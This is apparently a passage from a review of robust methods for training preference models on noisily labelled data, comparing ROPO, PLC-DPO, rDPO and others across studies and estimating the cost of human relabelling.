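SelectiveRM also requires a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong, since the best κ was close to one minus the flip rate. rDPO requires the same estimate, which is hard to get. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, to estimate the natural noise in five datasets. It flagged between 1 and 6% of labels in the three they later used, but 48% in a set of Reddit comparisons and 39% in Anthropic's dialogues, for which Fujisawa and colleagues estimated 25%. Setting κ or ε from either figure for Anthropic's dialogues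 would be a guess that depends on the detector.

### Whose method, whose judge, whose budget

In each of these papers, the proposed method performs best. Results from other groups are less favorable. In the CRM study, ROPO's loss performed worse than the ordinary loss when 40% of labels were flipped, with accuracy close to chance on two of the five tests. In Cho and colleagues' tests, ROPO came second on UltraFeedback, but in the worst of the 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark it won only 12.7% of comparisons with DPO. PLC-DPO's worst result was 41.2%. Cho and colleagues' main comparison also gave every method a single pass through the data, while ROPO had made large gains in its second and third passes.

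ROPO did hold up against added flips in the same study. With 30% of labels flipped, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with ROPO won 56.9% of comparisons with a DPO model trained on unflipped labels. The win rate was 61.9% for PLC-DPO, 38.8% for RE-PO and 33.8% for Dr. DPO. The comparisons used the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, so each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between ROPO and PLC-DPO could be due to chance, but their lead over RE-PO and Dr. DPO is too large for that.

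Random flips favour loss-based filters as well as robust losses. Because such flips follow no pattern, a model that has learned anything about the responses will tend to give them a high loss. Wrong labels that follow a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, would get a low loss, so ROPO and CRM would keep them. Outside information could catch these errors, but most filters in this section use none. Among those that do, only Yeh and Li's benchmark also tests a robust loss. In that benchmark, a vote of outside reward models helped rDPO about as much as it helped DPO.

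Language models or reward models also judged nearly all of the generated text, so a filter could score well by keeping labels that share the judge's bias. Held-out labels avoid this problem only if they are clean, as Wang and colleagues' results show.

None of the six papers compares a robust loss with human quality control at equal cost, but a rough calculation suggests the comparison would be worth making. Zhang and colleagues propose estimating a dataset's flip rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of it. For 60,000 pairs with 20% flips, that means 3,000 new labels. If people instead checked the 3,000 most suspect pairs, 80% of those labels were wrong, and every correction was right, the flip rate would fall to 16%. By the break-even rule, the dataset's value would rise from 21,600 clean pairs to about 27,700, the same gain as collecting about 17,000 more pairs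 with 20% flips. A robust loss costs almost nothing and could supply the ranking used to choose which 3,000 pairs to check.
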